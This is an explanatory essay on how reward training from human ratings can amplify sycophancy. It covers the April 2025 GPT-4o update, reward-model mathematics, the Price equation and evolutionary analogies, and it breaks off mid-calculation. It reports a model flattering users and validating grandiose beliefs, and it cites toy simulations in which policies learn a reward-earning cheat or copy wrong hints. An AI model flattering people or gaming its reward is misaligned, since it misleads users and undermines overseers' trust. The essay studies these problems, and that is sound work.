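# How training on a reward signal turns correlated side effects into selected behaviour

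## The argument and the background it needs

In research on language models, sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to please users with agreement or praise at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a more accurate one. Training then makes agreeable answers more common, although nobody asked for them. Some conclude that sycophancy has become a means to the training objective rather than a by-product of training, and that developers can therefore no longer excuse it as an unintended side effect.

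The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful" (reprinted in Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

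Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy, though it says only that each change "may have played a part". A small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery throughout this period. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier in the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

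### How ratings change a model

A language model gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and researchers call it a *policy* when they view it this way. Suppose a user shares a short story with a weak ending and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One policy might praise the ending in three answers out of ten and criticise it in the other seven. Praise for weak work is a *trait* of its responses, meaning a measurable property, and training can change how often it appears.

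A policy starts out as a model that developers pre-train to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. At this stage it continues text rather than responding as an assistant would. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions with good answers, and it learns to reply in that form.

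Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually builds on that fine-tuned model. The developer samples several of its responses to a prompt, and people pick the ones they prefer. People can't rate the millions of responses that training will produce, so the developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which response people prefer. It gives each response a single number.

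In the common Bradley–Terry version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, each answer should win half the time. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The comparisons record which answer the rater chose but not why. If raters tend to pick the answer that praises the short story, the reward model will learn to score praise for short stories highly, whether the raters found it kind, convincing or merely pleasant to read.

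The last step is the policy update. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the *reward signal*, the number that training is meant to raise. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the *base policy*, the policy before this stage. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training favours high-reward responses over the base policy's behaviour. After many rounds, the policy that praised weak endings three times in ten may do so six times in ten, though no one has written a flattering answer for it to copy.

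In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a particular answer that someone has supplied, whereas in RLHF, as Lambert explains, it learns which responses are better and which to avoid. The model usually generates those responses itself, so RLHF cannot select for a trait that never appears in them.

Current practice is more varied than this outline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely run the sequence only once; they keep revising the preference data, reward models and safety policies. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the human comparisons directly. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its behaviour rules and whether users like the response. The argument about flattery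 applies to any signal in such a mixture that tracks human approval.

### Narrow and broad senses of sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" in different senses. Shapira and colleagues use a narrow one that suits mathematical analysis. They take prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define a policy's sycophancy as how often its responses endorse that belief, averaged over these prompts. Mistakes the model would make without any hint of what the user thinks do not count.

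Other forms of sycophancy include praise, emotional reassurance and the quiet omission of criticism. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are open or conveyed through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a user's factual error, while only one covered implicit deference to a user's abilities or character. The choice of definition can even reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark that Ye and colleagues compare, and as the least sycophantic on another.

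The same team surveyed 106 experts. While 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Unwarranted praise scored high, while deference shown only in tone scored close to neutral. This matters for an argument about flattery and approval because raters may reward open praise and be indifferent to agreement on a point of fact, or the reverse, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

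Dictionaries describe a sycophant as someone who praises the powerful insincerely and out of self-interest, so the ordinary meaning of the word already includes a motive. Ye and colleagues follow the more recent convention of treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, with no assumption about intent. The argument below has to use the word in that sense, because otherwise its conclusion, that flattery serves a purpose, would already be part of the definition.

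### Means and side effects

A *means* is something a person brings about because it contributes to an end. A *side effect*, or by-product, results from pursuing the end but does not contribute to reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example, which compares two bombers. A terror bomber sets out to kill civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both kill the same number of people and are equally certain beforehand that they will. But the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if no civilians were nearby.

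Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this intuition into a test. Take an outcome of someone's action and imagine a guarantee that the outcome will happen even if the person does something else. If the guarantee makes the alternative just as good in the person's eyes, the person acted in order to bring the outcome about. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Guarantee Bob the money and he has no reason to light the fire. Guarantee that the car will be destroyed and he has as much reason as before. The money was his aim and the car a side effect, though he foresaw both. (Their full definition also covers people who act for several reasons at once.)

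Under this test, means can be intended as well as final ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot could leave out of its plan any step that was sure to happen anyway, so each step counts as intended. Ashton (2022) states the same idea as a rule that a side effect cannot be necessary for the intended outcome. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies it to systems that learn from reward, on the grounds that anyone who calls the ends intended must, for consistency, also call the necessary means intended.

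Regret doesn't change whether an effect is a means or a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life may hate doing it, but the amputation is still the means. The distinction matters morally because of the doctrine of double effect, the view that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even when the same harm would be wrong as a means.

### Five premises and a conclusion

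With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Flattery first appears in a model's responses without anyone aiming at it.
2. Flattery varies with approval: the responses that flatter tend to be the ones that people rate higher.
3. Training on a reward signal makes more frequent whatever varies with the reward.
4. After training, flattery is therefore present because it earned reward.
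5. What is present because it serves an objective is a means to that objective.
6. So flattery is no longer a mere by-product, and a developer cannot excuse it as one.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Researchers can test the first by comparing copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three families of open models on three tests of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on human preferences, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, however, 89% of experts had named preference learning as the primary cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different sycophantic behaviours appear at different stages.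 In all the base models they tested, a claim in the prompt already shifted the answer, and a professor's claim shifted it more than an unreliable source's. Giving up a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later version.

A behaviour that appears early in training may still have been intended, since people also select the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues searched the training data for material that activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from that stage. The people who assembled them presumably wanted helpful answers. Premise 1 requires only that nobody selected those datasets to produce flattery.

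Premise 2 is first about what raters prefer, and then about whether the reward model has learned that preference. A correlation is enough to make it true. Flattering responses might score well because they flatter, or because they are also warmer or better written.

Premise 3 is mathematical. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of it for an idealised form of training, in which a trait's covariance with a quantity that grows with the reward determines whether the trait becomes more or less common.

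Premise 3 is about how often flattery occurs, and premise 4 adds an empirical claim about the cause, that flattery itself earned the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can become more common without itself earning the reward. They built a small artificial policy, rewarded it for a hidden quality alone, and found that a trait correlated with that quality also became more common. They call such a trait a *hitchhiker*.

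Premise 5 is philosophical. The bombers and Bob choose their actions as means to ends they have in mind. Premise 5 applies the same word, "means", to a trait that a training process has kept because of its effect on a score.

The conclusion in 6 makes two claims. The first, that flattery is no longer a mere by-product, follows from 4 and 5. The second, that a developer cannot excuse it, is a moral claim about a person or a company, and it relies on the idea that a side effect is easier to excuse than a means. Developers do describe harms as unintended. OpenAI, for example, said the April update reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". Ashton observes that labelling a harm a side effect reduces culpability for it, so it matters a good deal whether the label is accurate.

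## How a training update raises whatever varies with reward

Premise 3 holds that training on a reward signal makes whatever varies with the reward more frequent. Whether that is true depends on what a single update does to a model and what many updates do to it over time.

### One score for a whole response

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which researchers write together as θ. Most reward training uses some version of the *policy-gradient update*. For a prompt x and a response y that the model has sampled, the update is

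change in θ = η · (r(x, y) − b) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y for prompt x. The gradient, ∇θ log π(y | x), is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The reward is r(x, y), and b is a baseline, often the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The difference r(x, y) − b is the *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

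A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

The update multiplies every term in this sum by the same advantage. Suppose the model is replying to the writer whose ending is weak. It opens with a warm greeting, correctly points out that the middle drags, praises the ending and closes with a bulleted list. The reward model scores the reply 0.8 above the baseline, entirely because of the remark about the middle. The update still applies the same factor of 0.8 to the greeting, the praise and the bullets. Some algorithms estimate a separate advantage for each token, but they have to derive those estimates from the same whole-response scores.

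Averaging over many responses removes part of this error. If bulleted lists appear as often in low-scoring replies as in high-scoring ones, the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. But if praise appears more often in the high-scoring replies, it becomes more common, whether or not it raised the scores.

### The best policy under a drift penalty

Single updates are noisy, so it is easier to ask which policy training would reach if it succeeded completely. Shapira and colleagues study the standard objective, which includes the penalty for drift. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

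average reward under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π / π_base) over responses from the new policy, and is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β weakens the penalty.

The solution has a simple form:

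π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x), the *normaliser*, is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to give r = (1/β) · [log(π* / π_base) + log Z] and substitute that for the reward in the objective. The terms in π_base cancel, leaving

(1/β) · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]

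Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is never below zero, so the expression is largest when π equals π*.

Training therefore reweights each response's old probability by an exponential of its score. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 4. Two responses with equal scores keep their original probability ratio.

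### The covariance theorem

Let g(x, y) measure a trait, for instance 1 if a response flatters and 0 if it does not. Under the new policy, the average of g is the base policy's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

change in g = (E[g · e^(βr)] − E[g] · E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

E stands for the average under the base policy. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Because Z is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether the trait becomes more or less common. This result, the central theorem of Shapira and colleagues, is exact at any β and holds for any bounded trait, so it applies to clear explanations and bulleted lists as well as flattery.

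When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β · Cov(g, r). For a trait that a response either has or lacks, this becomes

change in share ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

where p is the trait's share of responses under the base policy. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any level of pressure, the rate at which the trait changes as β rises is exactly Cov(g, r), measured under the policy that training would reach at that β. The approximation goes wrong at larger β only because it keeps using the base policy's covariance after the mixture of responses has changed.

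The covariance in these formulas compares different responses to the same prompt. For a prompt from someone sharing a poem, it is positive if the possible answers that praise the poem tend to score higher than those that don't. A difference between prompts has no effect alone, such as when people who share poems receive more praise than people who ask about tax, and the reward model also scores answers about poems higher. In this sense of "varies with the reward", premise 3 is a theorem about the ideal policy, at least under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, the relevant covariance is with e^(βr), which can have a different sign.

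### Flattery in one answer in five

Suppose that 60% of a base policy's answers are correct, that 20% flatter the user, and that flattery is independent of correctness. Suppose also that correctness adds 2 to the reward and flattery adds 0.5. Because the two amounts are added together, the exponential weight is the product of a factor for correctness and a factor for flattery, and each can be calculated separately.

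The odds of flattery start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers that flatter | Small-β formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 64.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 148 | 97.4% | 100% |

The small-β formula's estimate of the share of flattering answers is close at β = 1, much too low at β = 4, and above 100% beyond β = 10. The true share follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at about β = 2.8, where half the answers flatter, and flattens as fewer answers without flattery remain.

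Correctness rises much faster, from 60% to about 92% at β = 1 and to more than 99.9% at β = 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would be pleased, and rightly. But by β = 4 almost every answer is correct, so correctness no longer distinguishes one response from another, and nearly all the remaining difference in score comes from flattery. Most of the rise from 20% to 97.4% happens after accuracy has passed 90%. Reward models that score flattery only slightly too high can therefore still produce a policy that flatters almost all the time, if developers train against them hard enough. (Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every flattering answer would hold the share at 20% at every β.)

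The table would look the same if flattery itself earned nothing but always came with a warmer style worth half a point, because the calculation uses only the scores of answers with and without flattery.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this procedure. Let U(y) be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. Then

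change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The exponent is N − 1 because a response must beat N − 1 others to be returned, and it beats each with probability U. The factor N appears because any of the N samples could win. The formula describes the procedure exactly if ties are negligible. A simpler measure is whether answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. In tests with public reward models, this measure predicted whether drawing more samples would raise or lower agreement with false beliefs.

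Best-of-N depends on the ranking of scores, not on the gaps between them. If every flattering answer scores 0.01 above every other answer and nothing else affects the score, exponential reweighting at β = 10 raises flattery only from 20% to 21.6%. Choosing the best of ten samples raises it to 89.3%, because the chosen answer flatters unless all ten samples lack flattery, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰. A tiny but consistent preference in the reward model therefore matters much more in best-of-N than in penalised training.

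### The Price equation

Both theorems are special cases of an identity that George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970. Soubki and colleagues derive it for a single training step. Treat every possible pair of a prompt and a response as a member of a population, and let s be its score for some trait. The trait level T is the average of s. Let ω be a pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the old policy gives some probability to everything the new one can produce, the average of ω under the old policy is 1, and a new-policy average is an old-policy average weighted by ω. Writing s′ for the trait score after the update and Δs for s′ − s, the change in the trait level is

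ΔT = E[ω · s′] − E[s]
= E[ω · s] − E[s] + E[ω · Δs]
= Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The last line uses the fact that E[ω] = 1. Its first term, *selection*, is the change from making some responses more likely and others less likely. The second, *transmission*, is the change in the trait scores of the responses. In biology, transmission accounts for differences between offspring and their parents, as when very tall people have shorter children.

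The transmission term is zero for a trait of the output. Whether a reply praises a weak ending depends on the reply's words and the story it answers. The same words are just as flattering if a later version of the model writes them, so Δs = 0 and selection accounts for the whole change.

For traits inside the model, however, the transmission term may reflect a change in the trait or only in how the model encodes it. For example, researchers might measure sycophancy by how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction they associate with it. After an update, the same text can produce different activity, or the model may represent sycophancy in another direction. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring such traits at one layer and training only the layers after it.

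Substituting ω = e^(βr) / Z into the selection term gives the theorem for penalised training, and substituting ω = N · U^(N−1) gives the theorem for best-of-N. The Price equation itself holds for any update, including a badly tuned one.

### No variation, and rare high scores

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a trait found in half the responses, 0.16 for one in a fifth and about 0.01 for one in a hundred. It is zero when every response has the trait or none does, because there is no variation for the reward to select on. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base policy almost always answers correctly, whatever the user believes, reward training has almost no room to increase agreement with errors.

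Language models give nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice sampling limits what training can reinforce. If a trait occurs once in a thousand responses and the developer samples eight per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts will produce an example of it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this limit by varying how likely a base model is to produce a target behaviour before reward training begins, first with an exact string of text and then with a problem from a mathematics competition.

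Evidence from inside models also suggests that reward training mostly adjusts what a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features through training and found small, gradual shifts, concentrated in features for formatting. Adjusting those features by hand recovered around 80% of the gain from training. The question isn't settled, since other researchers have found that prolonged training can extend what a model can reason through. This disagreement matters little for flattery, because the models that Yang and colleagues examined were already sycophantic before preference training.

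Rare, very high scores cause a different problem. Suppose again that 20% of answers flatter, and that answers without flattery all score 0. Of the flattering answers, 99% score −0.5 and 1% score 3, perhaps because a particular turn of phrase exploits an error in the reward model. Flattery lowers the score by almost half a point on average, and at β = 1 its share of answers falls to 16.7%. At β = 2 its share rises to 52.4%, and over 90% of the flattering answers are then the rare, high-scoring ones. The exponential gives extreme scores more weight as β grows, so a trait can have a negative covariance with r and a positive one with e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and their guarantee based on average reward holds only up to some level of pressure that depends on the case. A developer who checks that flattery lowers the score on average, and then trains at a high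 β, may still end up with more flattery.

### Common responses and shared parameters

The closed form describes an endpoint. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms approximate it only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. Before convergence, an update can favour responses simply because they are already common.

The research group Geodesic shows how with a toy policy that chooses among three actions. Each action has its own parameter, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that parameter. In this case the average policy-gradient update to the parameter of action i is

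πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the action's current probability and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The action's advantage matters, but so does how often the policy already takes it. Let two actions earn 1 and the third earn 0, with starting probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%. Both good actions have an advantage of 0.6, yet the first receives an update of 0.18 and the second only 0.06. The gap between them widens, which makes the next pair of updates more unequal still. Geodesic proves that, in continuous time, the ratio between two equally good actions always grows in favour of the one that started ahead. Under the closed form that ratio would never change.

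An update can even move a behaviour in the opposite direction from the one its covariance with reward predicts. Suppose a policy flatters in twenty different wordings, each with a probability of 1% and a reward of 0.5. It also has one good plain answer, with a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.6, and one bad plain answer, with a probability of 30% and a reward of 0. Flattering answers average 0.5 and plain ones 0.375, so flattery covaries positively with reward. But each flattering wording is so rare that its update is tiny, while the good plain answer receives a large one, so the first step makes flattery less common. In a real model, the twenty wordings would share many parameters and tend to rise together, so this reversal would probably be weaker.

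Luck in sampling can also affect which action a policy learns to favour. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions with equal probabilities and updated the policy from small samples, different runs favoured different actions. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the spread. In another simulation, one action represented an honest solution that succeeded 80% of the time, and another represented a cheat that always earned the reward. When cheating was rare at the start, the policy learned the honest solution first, then moved to the cheat with enough further training, although some runs with small samples found the cheat early.

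A third simulation gave the policy two internal ways of reaching the same successful action, one well-intentioned and one not. Both earned the same reward in training, so whichever was more common at the start came to dominate. The training curves were indistinguishable either way, and the resulting policies behaved differently only in new situations. *Physics of RL* also uses a toy model to study reasoning aimed explicitly at getting reward. Such reasoning could take over even if it was unlikely at the start, but the less likely it was, the more varied the training had to be.

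Toy models show that two developers could train on the same reward and get different amounts of flattery because their models started with different tendencies. Geodesic states that toy models do not prove that the same thing happens in language models.

Shared parameters also weaken the link between how much a model flatters on a given prompt and how flattery is rewarded on that prompt. The covariance theorem assumes that training can choose the best distribution for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding praise for short stories may also increase praise for business plans, even if the reward model would have scored blunt advice higher there. The Price equation still holds, because ω reflects whatever the update did to each response, but ω cannot be calculated from the business-plan scores alone.

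### Accounting for change and explaining it

The Price equation cannot predict the effect of an update, because it requires ω, how much more likely each response became, which is known only after the update. It can only break down a change that has already happened. The closed form can predict the change because it derives ω from the reward, but it applies to an ideal case that real training only approximates.

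The equation also lacks causal content for a more basic reason than timing. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that it is a version of the product rule from calculus, applied to changes of any size. An average is the sum of values, each multiplied by its frequency. When both values and frequencies change, the total change splits arithmetically into one part for each. The same split appears in demography and in the economics of wage gaps. Frank argues that it supports causal claims only with added assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

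Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for studying reward training, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address those pressures and not only the trait itself.

Biologists have argued over the same issue for decades. The statistician Ronald Fisher tried to isolate natural selection by estimating each gene's average effect on reproductive success while holding the other genes constant. Frank explains that these estimates can be read as causal effects if one imagines substituting a gene at random and leaving the rest of the organism unchanged. Many biologists still reject Fisher's interpretation, partly because genes interact. The matching intervention for flattery would be to add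 or remove praise in a response, without changing anything else, and see whether the score changes.

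## When a trait is selected for, and when it only comes along

Premise 4 is that flattery itself earned reward, which covariance alone cannot establish. Evolutionary biologists faced the same problem long before language models, and the philosopher Elliott Sober gave them terms for it.

### Sober's sorting toy

In 1984 Sober described a toy containing large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Disks with holes divide the toy into levels, and the holes get smaller further down. When you shake the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom. The balls at the bottom are both small and green, but they got there only because they are small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have stayed at the top.

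Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the two relations. There is *selection of* a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and *selection for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. If reaching the bottom counts as success, the toy shows selection of green balls and selection for small ones.

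Hearts are a biological example. They pump blood and make a thumping noise, so in a population where only some animals have hearts, the same animals do both. If animals with hearts leave more offspring, pumping and thumping spread at the same rate, although only the pumping helps. Sober (2010) points out in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that biologists have long known how such links arise. One gene can affect two traits, and genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, which biologists call genetic hitchhiking.

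The covariance theorem is about selection of a trait, while premise 4 is a claim about selection for flattery.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that when two traits always occur together, natural selection provides no basis for saying that one was selected for and the other only came along. Frogs snap at flies, and where frogs live almost every small black dot in the air is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots make the same movements, eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring. On Fodor's view, nothing about natural selection makes this selection for catching flies rather than for catching dots.

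The answer seems to depend on what would happen if the dots were not flies. Fodor considers whether a mind could settle that. If Granny breeds zinnias for market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, she is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. But natural selection has no mind. A law about which traits improve fitness might also settle it, but Fodor thinks there are no such laws, because almost any trait helps in some circumstances and harms in others.

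Sober replies that claims about selection for a trait are causal, and that scientists test causal claims by intervening. Fodor and his co-author Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini agree that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Biologists do much the same when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Although the experimenter has a mind, the experiment uncovers a causal fact that already existed. Sober also thinks there are general truths about selection, as long as they specify the circumstances. For example, if males greatly outnumber females in a randomly mating population, and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there is selection for producing daughters.

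Fodor linked evolution with reinforcement learning, the process by which animals come to repeat what has been rewarded. Stevan Harnad disputes Fodor's conclusions in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, an exchange between the two, Harnad argues that "fellow-travelers", traits that only come along with a selected trait, are no problem for either process. A breeder can select for one of two coupled traits and ignore the other, and differences in reproductive success can select for one trait in the same way without a breeder.

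The distinction is easier to draw for language models than for frogs. Fodor accepted that the way Sober's toy works settles what it sorts for, and in reward training the developer can test the sorting mechanism directly. A reward model will score any text, including responses the policy would never write. If every flattering answer in a training run was also warm, the developer can still write a cold answer that flatters and a warm one that doesn't, and see how the reward model scores each.

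If flattery and warmth went together in every comparison that raters made, those comparisons cannot show which of the two the raters liked, and the reward model may have learned to score either. Testing the reward model would show what training rewards, but not what people wanted.

### A trait that follows a hidden quality

In the artificial policy that Soubki and colleagues built, the causes are known because the researchers chose them. The policy picks one of 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Every pair of a prompt and an action has a hidden quality z, drawn from a normal distribution. The chance of earning the reward rises with z and depends on nothing else. Each pair also has or lacks a trait, according to the value of

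m = μ + γz + √(1 − γ²) · ξ

Here ξ is random noise, unrelated to quality. The pair has the trait if m is above zero. The number μ sets how common the trait is at the start, and γ sets how closely it follows quality. Quality therefore causes both the reward and the trait, and adding the trait to an action would not change its reward.

Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative. Reward changed in the same way in every setting because only the trait differed. This is selection of a trait without selection for it, so premise 4 does not follow from premise 3.

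Soubki and colleagues also give two examples from animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The other example is the long-tailed widowbird, an African bird whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. In an experiment published in 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully.

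When Andersson changed only the tail, mating success rose. By Sober's definition, that is evidence of selection for long tails, at least through their effect on mating, although Soubki and colleagues treat the long tail as a sign of fitness that does not itself increase the number of surviving descendants. Flattery could likewise be selected for if raters respond to the praise itself and not to another merit that tends to come with it.

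### Features inside a model

The same team tested the Price equation on traits inside a real model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while training it on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some texts. Before training, they chose five features whose activity correlated positively with correctness (about 0.26), five that correlated negatively (about −0.38) and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, while the others mostly changed little.

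For the ten features that correlated with correctness, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98, although the prediction still relies on the updated model. The equation can therefore account for changes in a real model from a sample of 512 responses. But it would fit just as well whether a feature helped the model reach right answers or only tended to be active when the model reached them.

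Those runs left the measured layer unchanged, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with every layer free to change. For the positive features, the transmission term, which measures changes in how strongly the same text activates a feature, was now on average 55% as large as the total observed change. For the negative features it was 2%. One feature became less active over the first three updates even though selection favoured the responses that activated it. The trend in an internal trait can therefore differ from the direction of selection.

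### Copying a hint

The experiment closest to sycophancy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical prompt included another person's suggestion of option D, the problem (36 + 22) × 6 and four possible answers. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no suggestion. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0, whether or not it matched the suggestion. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question, and the team repeated every condition with three random seeds.

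To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues asked the model 512 further questions, each in two versions that differed only in which wrong option the hint named. The score was how often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint named it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint named the other. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

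Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less reliable hints, or none, scored close to 0. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within 0.033.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it, and hint-copying fits that definition. But the design also gives copying a way to earn reward. The paper does not make this comparison, but the payoffs follow from its set-up:

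| Hint is right | Average reward for copying | For guessing | For avoiding the hint and guessing | Copying after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Almost total |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | Almost total |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.03 | Almost total |

The models learned to copy the hint in exactly the cases where copying earned more reward than guessing. For a model that can do the arithmetic, the hint would need to be more reliable, because it would have to be right more often than the model's own answers. This model's unaided accuracy was probably low, since the 16-token limit on responses left little room for working, but the paper does not report it. When the hint was right only 10% of the time, avoiding it would have earned slightly more than guessing, but the models did not noticeably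 learn to do so.

These models learned to follow wrong hints almost every time, most likely because copying hints made their answers correct more often during training, and correct answers earned the reward. If so, copying was itself a rewarded trait, even though nothing in the reward refers to hints. If copying had only accompanied better arithmetic, the models should have followed wrong hints less as they improved, because a model that answers correctly agrees with a hint only when the hint is right.

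### A hitchhiker that stops at 30%

A strict hitchhiker, a trait that earns no reward itself but tends to occur with something that does, behaves differently. Suppose half of a base policy's answers are correct, and flattery appears in 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so 20% of answers flatter overall. This might happen if answers that begin with clear reasoning tend to be both correct and flattering. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whether or not it flatters.

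Flattery still covaries with reward, because 75% of the flattering answers are correct and only about 44% of the others are. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. It does not change the mixture within the correct answers, since they all have the same score, or within the wrong ones. The share of answers that flatter is therefore

10% + 20% × (share of answers that are correct)

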